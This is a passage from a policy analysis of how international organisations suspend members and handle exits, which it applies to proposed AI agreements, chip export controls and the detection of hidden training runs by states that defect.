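A former member's surviving obligation keeps the case open even if that state refuses to help. The Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting these crimes, and every remaining member has a duty to arrest a wanted person who enters its territory. A suspect has to avoid those countries and hope that friendly governments stay in power at home. But the ICC does not hold trials without the accused, so it can do little until a government hands the suspect over. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, still rules against Russia even though Russia does not take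 part.

A duty to answer for past acts is easier to preserve than a duty to refrain from future ones. The state accepted the rules before the acts took place, and the Appeals Chamber stressed that states join and leave knowing what Article 127 says. The departing government cannot undo acts that are already over, and witnesses who have fled can describe them to investigators abroad. Enforcement may need only one arrest, which another country or a later government can make.

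A duty to refrain requires the government that has left to keep complying and other states to keep checking that it does. Such checks became impossible in North Korea once the inspectors had gone. Lasting obligations can also conflict in principle with the right to withdraw, which the Appeals Chamber accepted would not be effective if the Court could exercise its jurisdiction indefinitely. Governments would also be less willing to join a treaty they could never really leave.

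Article 127 therefore extends the duty to refrain only through the notice year. A government planning new crimes can give notice, wait 12 months and then commit them largely beyond the Court's reach. Drafters who want longer restraint can write in a longer notice period, which also gives voters and courts more time to reverse the decision to withdraw.

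## What studies of many suspensions and exits have found

Duterte's arrest and Hungary's return to the ICC are single cases, so they don't show how often members leave, return or give way. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas count 488 cases since 1914 in which a state withdrew from an international organisation or the other members suspended it. About 80 percent were withdrawals. They found the cases mainly by searching news reports, and they include only treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Their count therefore omits Russia's exclusion from the G8 and North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no secretariat of its own.

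### Whom members suspend

In a 2024 draft, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, the same two researchers list 104 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, not counting those for unpaid dues. More than half followed what they call democratic backsliding, which includes coups, seriously flawed elections and human rights abuses.

Most governments that backslide keep their seats. *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, which summarizes von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's study of 1980 to 2010, reports that members shield geopolitically important states, particularly those with a lot of oil. Voting rules and a large membership also make suspension less likely, because they give more governments a chance to block it. Both findings fit the deterrence condition, in which q falls when members would lose a lot by excluding an offender or when many others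 must agree.

A written suspension clause does not guarantee that an organization will use it. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014), an early version of this research, examined 229 charters. Of these, 77 allowed suspension, and 18 combined it with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Only five of those 18 organizations had ever suspended a member for political backsliding, while some organizations without any such clause had done so.

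Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Incidences of Membership Suspension*, compared five regional bodies from 1991 to 2014. The African Union and its predecessor suspended members ten times, the Arab League twice and the OAS once. The European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations suspended none. According to their list of cases, *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations*, nine of the 13 suspensions followed coups. The other four concerned an unconstitutional change of government, two leaders who clung to power and the Syrian government's violence against civilians. The African Union is not necessarily the strictest of the five, since it also had more coups to respond to. But Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, found that regional bodies' responses to breaches of democratic norms vary greatly, even in democratic regions.

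Nine of the African Union's ten suspensions had ended by the time Hardt and Sasley compiled *Dates of Suspension and Readmittance*. The shortest lasted just over four months and the longest almost five years, with a median of 13 months. A country could return early even if the coup had succeeded. Egypt was readmitted in June 2014, days after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, became president. Mauritania returned in 2007, but had another coup the next year and was suspended again.

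Most of these cases concern who governs a country, so they are weak evidence about agreements on arms or technology. Economic and security breaches seldom lead to suspension, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest in their 2014 draft that this is because such disputes usually involve several states, which tend to settle them by negotiation or arbitration. A coup, by contrast, happens on a known date, and the government responsible can in principle reverse it alone.

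Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the main exception, because many organisations had to decide how to treat the same security breach. In *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, Burmester and von Borzyskowski cover more than 90 bodies in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. They estimate when a body first takes a measure that excludes Russia, and how far it then goes. They distinguish measures adopted by the organisation itself, such as the Council of Europe's expulsion of Russia, from those carried out by a coalition of members, such as the G7's refusal to go to Sochi. They conclude that the members' preferences and the organisation's authority together shape whether it acts and what it does. The contrast between the G8 and the G20 illustrates the role of preferences, and the Council of Europe's express power to expel illustrates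 the role of authority.

### What suspension does to a state

The effect of a suspension is hard to measure because the suspension usually comes within days or weeks of the event that provoked it. Suppose ten countries have coups and the other members suspend the five where the army killed the most people. If investors then leave those five faster than the rest, the cause may be the suspensions or the killings. Researchers call this a selection problem because the suspended states differed from the others before the suspensions.

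Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas try to solve this problem in two ways. They first compare each country with itself in other years, adjusting for coups, wars, falling democracy scores and economic growth. They measure its reputation by a commercial rating of political risk from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer countries. The rating is available only from 1984, and their analysis of it ends in 2017. In the year of a suspension, a country's score was 2.7 points lower than otherwise expected, which is 18 percent of a standard deviation. A separate 0-to-12 score for the safety of investments was 0.28 points lower.

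The second method is a two-stage model. The first stage estimates which countries are likely to have a coup, a war or another serious violation, and so qualify for suspension. The second stage looks only at countries that had one, corrects for their not being a random sample, and compares suspended members with those in good standing. Suspended states still had lower political risk scores, but the drop in the investment score was no longer statistically significant.

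This deals with only part of the problem, because the first stage predicts who breaks the rules but not which rule-breakers the members choose to punish. The researchers argue that members are more likely to suspend the worst offenders, yet their measure of backsliding gives the same value to a bloody coup and a moderate fall in a democracy score. A coup also directly lowers the risk rating, which includes points for government stability and for keeping the army out of politics. Some of the 2.7 points therefore probably reflect the severity of the coup.

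The drop varied. When the researchers divided states by type of government, the drop was significant only for those between democracy and autocracy. They suggest that autocracies have little reputation to lose and that established democracies have more secure reputations. Poorer states lost more than richer ones, and suspensions by organisations made up mostly of democracies did more damage to the risk score.

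Suspended states were also more likely to face later sanctions from the UN Security Council and others. After Guinea-Bissau's coup in April 2012, for example, West African states, the African Union and the organisation of French-speaking countries suspended the country that month, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in May. Suspension by a state's neighbours may make it easier for others to impose sanctions, though a serious coup could also provoke both responses.

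Suspension had no detectable effect on democracy scores, the time until the next election or the intensity of civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended states, which the researchers attribute mainly to the crisis that led to the suspension. They had no worldwide data on smaller concessions, such as lifting a state of emergency or appointing a transitional government, so their results may miss some concessions that suspension achieves.

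The results may also understate the value of a power to suspend, because the data leave out governments that gave up a planned breach for fear of suspension. Most governments in the data had decided that the breach was worth the risk, and they are the hardest to influence. The study is therefore better evidence about punishing breaches than about deterring them. Its finding on punishment matches the case of Honduras, where suspension did not restore the president whom the army had removed.

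### How often states leave, and how many return

States withdrew from international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no upward trend, and they estimate that governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. The United States, for example, announced in 2018 that it was leaving the Universal Postal Union, but it won better terms on postal charges and cancelled its exit before the notice period ended.

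The researchers see withdrawal mainly as a way to bargain. States are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have moved away from other members' preferences, or when their power is declining and they expect less influence later. Populism and nationalism explain some exits but do not predict exits in general.

The researchers also do not find that states are more likely to leave bodies with tough enforcement. This would encourage anyone who wants strong penalties in an agreement, but the evidence conflicts. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) cites one study that found more withdrawals from bodies with greater authority and another that found no relationship. States that dislike strong enforcement may also avoid joining such bodies, in which case exit figures would not reflect their objection.

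According to the 2024 article, 40 percent of departing states later rejoin; the 2026 paper finds that about half do. Some take a long time to return. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1983 and rejoined in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in October 2016, after the other members threatened to suspend it, and rejoined in 2020 under a new president.

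Leaving harms states even if they later return. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report that rating firms tend to downgrade states that leave or lose their membership rights. They also report that other countries sign fewer treaties with these states, which are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. In a comment on the publisher's page for the book, the political scientist Robert Keohane notes that withdrawal affects reputations more than material interests.

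The researchers told the politics blog Duck of Minerva, in *6+1 Questions* (2026), that future exits may differ from past ones. The data end in 2022, and in January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, though only a handful of these are formal intergovernmental organisations.

### When departures kill an organisation

The 2024 article follows 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and 136 of them died. An organisation counts as dead if it has fewer than three members, closes its secretariat or holds no full meeting for ten years, but not if another body replaces or absorbs it. The statistical model estimates how a withdrawal changes the risk of death in the following year, after adjusting for factors such as the organisation's size, region and purpose.

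Neither an ordinary withdrawal nor the number of states that left in the same year made a clear difference to whether an organisation died. Only 7 percent of the organisations that died had ever lost a member through withdrawal.

The departure of a founding member was more dangerous to an organisation. The coefficient that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report implies roughly five times the usual risk of death, with a margin of error from about 1.4 times to almost 20. This may be because founders take legitimacy and leadership with them, but they may also leave because the organisation is already failing, as happened with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, at the end of the Cold War.

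Organisations seemed more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. Of the 51 that lost one, five died. All 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 survived, and it later rejoined six. The researchers suggest that the shock can lead to reform, or that the remaining members cooperate more easily without a state that disagreed with them. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Britain left in 2012 and eight more countries followed over the next five years, but the agency still exists.

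The evidence that losing a powerful member is good for an organisation is weak. The model's estimate implies that the risk of death falls almost to zero, probably only because no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. The researchers also found that organisations did better when the departing state came back, but a state can rejoin only if the organisation has survived. Some members are also hard to replace. Australia mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. Without Australia, the association had little influence over the market, and it was dissolved within a few years.

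### What officials expect to work

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, surveyed staff of international organisations to learn what makes members comply. They invited about 12,000 officials from 35 bodies in 2021, and 978 answered the main question. Each official read a description of an imaginary organisation and judged how far its members would comply. The researchers varied four features of the description at random, so other differences between real organisations could not explain differences in the answers.

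| Feature | Alternative | Change in expected compliance, on a scale from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It can impose economic sanctions | It can only name and shame | +0.17 |
| All members can take part in decisions | A few powerful states dominate | +0.15 |
| It checks compliance with its own inspections and other sources | It relies on members' own reports | +0.08, not statistically significant |
| Outside experts help produce its research | Its own staff do this alone | +0.06, not statistically significant |

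The effects are small. An increase of 0.17 would result if about one official in 12 changed their answer from "barely comply" to "comply". The survey measures what officials believe rather than what governments do. Few officials replied, and they may differ from those who did not.

Tokhi and colleagues conclude that sanctions and fair procedures improve compliance more than inspections do. Their figures do not firmly support this ranking, because the gap between the estimates for sanctions and inspections is only about half as large as its margin of error. The deterrence condition also implies that inspections matter most when an organisation can punish what they reveal. They report the effect of each feature separately and do not test inspections and sanctions in combination.

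The experiment compared naming and shaming with economic sanctions. It did not include suspension, which resembles both. Like naming and shaming, suspension damages a state's reputation and often leaves its trade untouched. It is closer to an economic sanction when membership brings money or market access that the other members can withhold, as it did for Hungary.

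## What AI agreements and proposals say about suspension and exit

Members of an AI agreement could withhold advanced computing chips from a state that broke it, much as the EU withheld money from Hungary. The human rights treaty and the two declarations described below don't provide for this, but several proposals do. The United States already grants and refuses access to chips through its own export rules.

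### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in 2024. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, and to address the risks from private companies. But it excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. A government that secretly trained a dangerous model in a military laboratory would probably not be breaking the treaty.

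A party can denounce the convention at any time without giving reasons. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a notice received on 10 January would end its duties on 1 May. The convention lists no obligations that survive exit, so only the defaults of the Vienna Convention apply.

The convention has no clause on suspending or expelling a party that violates it. Parties report on what they have done, set up national bodies to oversee compliance, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Their joint conference can restrict a member state's participation only if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for a serious violation of the Council's principles. A similar rule covers states outside the Council if its Committee of Ministers has cut relations with them. The negotiators evidently had Russia in mind, since it had remained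 a party to other Council treaties after its expulsion. The measure is a demotion, because a restricted state would still have to obey the convention.

Adding a stronger sanction later would be difficult, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. Any party can also block a state from joining if that state is outside the Council and did not help negotiate the text.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to enter into force. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still described entry into force as a future event in a version from March 2026. If the article was correct, the convention had no parties yet, and its signatories only had to refrain from defeating its purpose.

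### Two declarations and a new organisation

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 has no clause on breach, suspension or exit. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers promise to build in ways of shutting their models down and, "where appropriate", to support independent testing. All signers commit to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but they have not set up a body to do this and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A signer therefore has no seat or vote to lose. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

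Pax Silica is a US-led declaration on securing the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that by June 2026 it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, and that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that some observers in India see it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. That power would rest with the governments that control the chokepoints, and they could use it against members as easily as against outsiders.

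Signers of a non-binding declaration can leave it or drop a partner as informally as members of the G8 could. Pax Silica also offers little basis for punishing reckless development. In a second declaration under the same initiative, nearly three dozen countries committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

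China has chosen a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Shanghai government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Cuba and Venezuela (MITSMR Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Iran and Sudan signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026). This will be an intergovernmental organisation whose members could in principle lose their rights. The Vienna Convention's default rules apply wherever its founding agreement does not cover breach or exit. But other bodies have suspended or excluded Russia, Cuba and Sudan, so these governments have good reason to be wary of strong membership sanctions.

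### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. They drafted 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to halt work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, and define it as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this halt.

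The limits depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, counted in individual arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ban starts at 10²³ for further training of models that already exist.

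The upper limit is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. For the same reason, they would restrict research on more efficient training methods and chips.

States would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the reporting rule but would struggle to reach the banned amount of computation.

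Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously, using cameras and power measurements, for example, and could rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If there were credible signs of a hidden site, the state concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body.

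### Who decides on a breach

The Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Council could rule that there was a violation. It could then order more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

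The draft contains no power to suspend or expel a member. The main benefit of membership is the right to own and run large numbers of AI chips under supervision. The draft reserves this right for members and normally forbids them to sell AI chips to non-members. An order to give up hardware therefore comes close to a demotion, although the offender would still be a member with all of its duties.

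Keeping the Council small means the coalition could admit 100 more states without giving any of them a veto over sanctions, unless the Council chose to make them Council members. The Council can also amend the agreement by itself, so it could tighten the rules after new members joined. However, a small state might hesitate to join a treaty that two other states can rewrite.

The consensus rule does not work well against the two founders. Unlike the EU's Article 7, the draft does not exclude an accused Council member from voting, so China or the United States could apparently block a ruling against itself, and even an inspection of its territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence service and on the article that lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence". Members do not need the Council's approval before taking these actions, although the Council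 reviews each one. If one founder accuses the other, the draft therefore provides almost nothing between a complaint and measures that the accuser can take alone, including sanctions and force.

### Leaving the draft treaty

A state may withdraw on the same grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of the treaty's three and may not keep what it acquired as a member. During the notice period, it must ship its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable.

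If a member gave notice on 1 January 2030, inspectors would spend the year checking that it was removing or disabling the equipment. From January 2031 it would be an outsider and could not normally buy new chips from members. Any member with credible evidence that the country was working towards superintelligence could take Protective Actions against it. The draft does not state whether a country that kept its chips would still cease to be a member after 12 months. If it did, it would remain responsible under ordinary treaty law for the breach of keeping them.

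Scher and colleagues also tried to prepare for withdrawal before any member gives notice. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent, which would depend partly on the risk of the buyer later leaving. Chips go out of date within a few years, whereas a factory could supply a former member with new ones for much longer. The Council could also cap worldwide chip production so that no state built up a stockpile before leaving.

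The paper mentions stronger options that are not in the agreement text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep running. A state that left would then lose the use of its chips without having to hand them over.

### Making chips and trade depend on good regulation

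Other proposals use trade as the incentive and leave the membership rules open. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and stop outsiders from undercutting them, for instance through controls on chip exports. The essay sets out these commitments but has no draft clauses on how members would suspend a state or how a state would leave.

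*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) developed the trade incentive further. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than individual companies, for meeting safety standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Each country might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate.

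Like a FATF listing, losing a certificate would harm a country more than losing its seat. The decision to withdraw a certificate would also rest on an assessment of the country's regulation, so other governments would not have to vote on whether to punish it, though they might still put pressure on the assessors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for chips alone, under which a country without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

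All these schemes need a way to tell whether a country is complying. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules for developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

### American chip licences

The nearest working example of graduated access is the American system of export licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described shortly before the rule was repealed. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying advanced chips. Most other countries could each import only about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, although a country could raise its limit by making a security agreement with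 the United States.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It then decided on access case by case. In November it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. A July 2026 headline in MITSMR Middle East linked a further relaxation for the Emirates to their support in the conflict with Iran.

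Firms can also be demoted. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department revoked the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American chipmaking equipment into their factories in China. It gave them 120 days' notice and later replaced the permission with one-year approvals, so the factories could keep running but depended on a yearly decision by the US government.

Unlike membership sanctions, these are licensing decisions by one government. The United States did not need a vote, a finding of breach or the consent of other chip-producing countries, and the buyers had not joined an agreement that gave them a right to the chips. The US government can therefore easily raise or lower access in small steps. It can also reward a country for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and a new president can abolish the whole scale, as happened after four months. Members of an agreement could use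 similar steps, but they would have to agree on the penalty for each breach and persuade every important supplier to apply the same limits.

The table compares the terms. "Not drafted" means that the proposal has no treaty clause on the point.

| Agreement or proposal | Benefit withheld | Who decides | Notice period | Duties after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Part in the parties' conference, only after expulsion from the Council or a break in relations | The conference | Three months, then to the start of the next month | Only the defaults of treaty law |
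| Paris Call | None specified | Nobody | None | None |
| Pax Silica | Possibly cooperation on supply chains | Each government for itself | None needed | No binding duties |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | The Executive Council, by consensus | 12 months | No lasting promise, but the state must give up its larger groups of chips before leaving and may face force if it pursues superintelligence |
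| O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* | Chips and a share in the benefits of AI | Not drafted | Not drafted | Not drafted |
| Trager and co-authors' certification | Export markets and specialised chips | The new organisation certifies, and states apply the bans | Not drafted | Not drafted |
| American chip licences | Chips and chipmaking equipment | The United States alone | None guaranteed; 120 days for Samsung and SK Hynix | American limits on reselling chips already delivered |

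## Would suspension restrain a defector from an AI agreement?

No AI agreement with real penalties has yet faced a defector, so the evidence has to come from the separate steps on which a penalty depends. Suppose governments adopted a ban on large training runs like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and one member secretly began such a run. Suspension would restrain that member only if six premises held:

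1. The other members detect the breach in time.
2. They agree to act, even against a leading AI power.
3. The defector loses something it needs and cannot replace, such as chips, cloud computing, AI models or safety information.
4. Limits and inspections continue during the suspension.
5. The loss comes before the gain is irreversible.
6. A way back makes staying in the agreement better than leaving it.

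If each of the six premises independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be only about 26 percent (0.8⁶). In practice, some are much weaker than others. The most doubtful are that members would act against a leading power and that they would act before it had what it wanted.

### Finding a hidden training run

Thousands of AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, which makes them hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well outsiders could find sites of different sizes, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

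- A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and normally needs large water-cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. Satellites can usually spot it.
- A site of 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets.
- A site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, but a defector would. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far have no traceable owner. A secret site might not need the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

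Better software also makes hiding easier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability. Members would have to keep lowering the limit on computation and look for smaller and smaller buildings.

On the other hand, a defector has to do more than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that developers first use a great deal of computation on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. This earlier work gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to notice the defection. A defector that rented its computing could split the run into small jobs to hide it, but *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that cloud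 providers could probably detect this.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that verification lowers the value of cheating if it keeps a defector from building a large lead. This works well for an agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals, but less well for one meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, because one hidden site might be enough to build it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

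### Acting against a leading power

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement to limit AI training, signed by China and the members of NATO. He expects that unless the signatories could switch off each other's chips, the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply, and their main reason to comply would be their reputation.

The United States is the clearest example. It has the leading chip designer and many of the leading AI developers, so other members could not easily withhold either from it. But it depends on foreign factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. In principle, their governments could block sales to American firms. But all three rely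 on the United States for their defence, much as Antigua did, and existing American data centres would keep running even if sales stopped.

Arms control gives little reason to think that suspension would restrain a defector. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, a treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States had no seat or supplies to take away in return, so it could only stop complying itself.

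Two leading powers might still deter each other from breaching the agreement, because each could respond to a breach by resuming its own training. The threat is credible, since neither wants to fall behind. But the deterrent is fear of a renewed race rather than suspension, and carrying out the threat would destroy the agreement. The sceptics therefore seem right that suspension would not restrain the United States. China is harder to judge because it still depends on foreign technology.

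### What a defector could not replace

Chinese developers are short of computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. It forecasts that Huawei will probably not catch up by 2030, because export controls limit the company's most important ways of expanding. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

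China makes up part of the difference abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese developers have also used smuggled chips and trained models on the outputs of American ones. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the American government and AI companies moved to block all three routes at once in November 2026. Chinese models may now trail by up to nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

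A nine-month delay is a real loss, but it would not stop a determined government. Carrying out the threat also weakens it, because the country cut off turns to its own suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive says his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before American controls shut it out. By the time President Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects two domestic firms to dominate the market for AI servers. Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, though it still trails Nvidia's best (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

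For most other countries the loss would be nearly total, because they have neither a chip industry nor a large enough market to build one. So the third premise holds well for most possible members, partly for China, and hardly for the United States.

Whether suspension would restrain a defector also depends on which benefit members withhold. A cloud provider can close an account within hours and keep the computing power, while a chip exporter can only refuse further shipments. An agreement that offered newcomers rented computing power would therefore give members more to withhold later, but governments that expect a dispute will want to own their chips for that reason.

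Withholding safety information from a suspended state would be a poor sanction, because an accident caused by the lack of a warning could harm the other members too. Members could keep warning the state about dangerous failures but withhold research that would help it build more powerful models.

### Keeping inspectors in the country

The agreement can require a suspended state to keep obeying the limits and admitting inspectors, as the chemical weapons treaty required of Syria. The government may refuse, as Iran did, but if the other members expelled the state, they would lose the right to demand either.

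The other members would lose knowledge of how the defector uses its chips. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Inspectors at declared sites can check this. They would not see a secret site, but they might notice that chips or engineers were missing from the declared ones.

Governments also have honest reasons to dislike inspections, which can expose military and commercial secrets. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. Cryptography may offer a partial solution. Lawfare describes methods that would let a state prove what it had run on its computers without revealing the underlying data. Members would have to install such tools before a dispute, since a state that has just lost its chip supply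 is unlikely to accept new ones.

They also need sources that don't depend on the defector's consent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that pictures of two sites did not match what the companies had announced.

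If the other members keep a defector in the agreement, they therefore continue to get useful information as long as it lets inspectors work. If it turns inspectors away, they learn very little from its membership, and they should treat the refusal as a further breach with its own penalty.

### A race against the training run

In this hypothetical timeline, a member with hidden chips equal to 10,000 H100s starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, the run passes the limit after 28 hours and ends after 116 days. That length is realistic. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* quotes an Epoch AI researcher as writing that large runs often took up to 90 days, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

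The other members detect the run on day 60, decide on a suspension by day 80 and cut off chips and cloud computing by day 90. Deciding in 20 days is fast but possible under the draft's short deadlines. The first deadline gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Supplies stop | Training ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | Day 116 | 26 days early |
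| Detection takes 120 days, not 60 | Day 150 | Day 116 | 34 days late |
| The decision takes 40 days, not 20 | Day 110 | Day 116 | 6 days early |
| Cutting supplies takes 20 days, not 10 | Day 100 | Day 116 | 16 days early |
| The defector has 20,000 chips, not 10,000 | Day 90 | Day 58 | 32 days late |
| Better software cuts the computation needed to a sixth | Day 90 | Day 19 | 71 days late |
| The notice period is four months, not 12 | Day 90 | Day 116 | No change |

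Better software does the most to make the response too late, and one year of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimates would be enough. Doubling the time to detection or the number of chips would also be enough. A slower decision matters less, unless it is very slow. If members had to wait the three months that treaty law normally requires before suspending the treaty, supplies would not stop until day 160.

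Members could gain the most time by finding the site before training starts. If they noticed it 30 days earlier, they could cut supplies on the first day of the run. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members might see the site being built.

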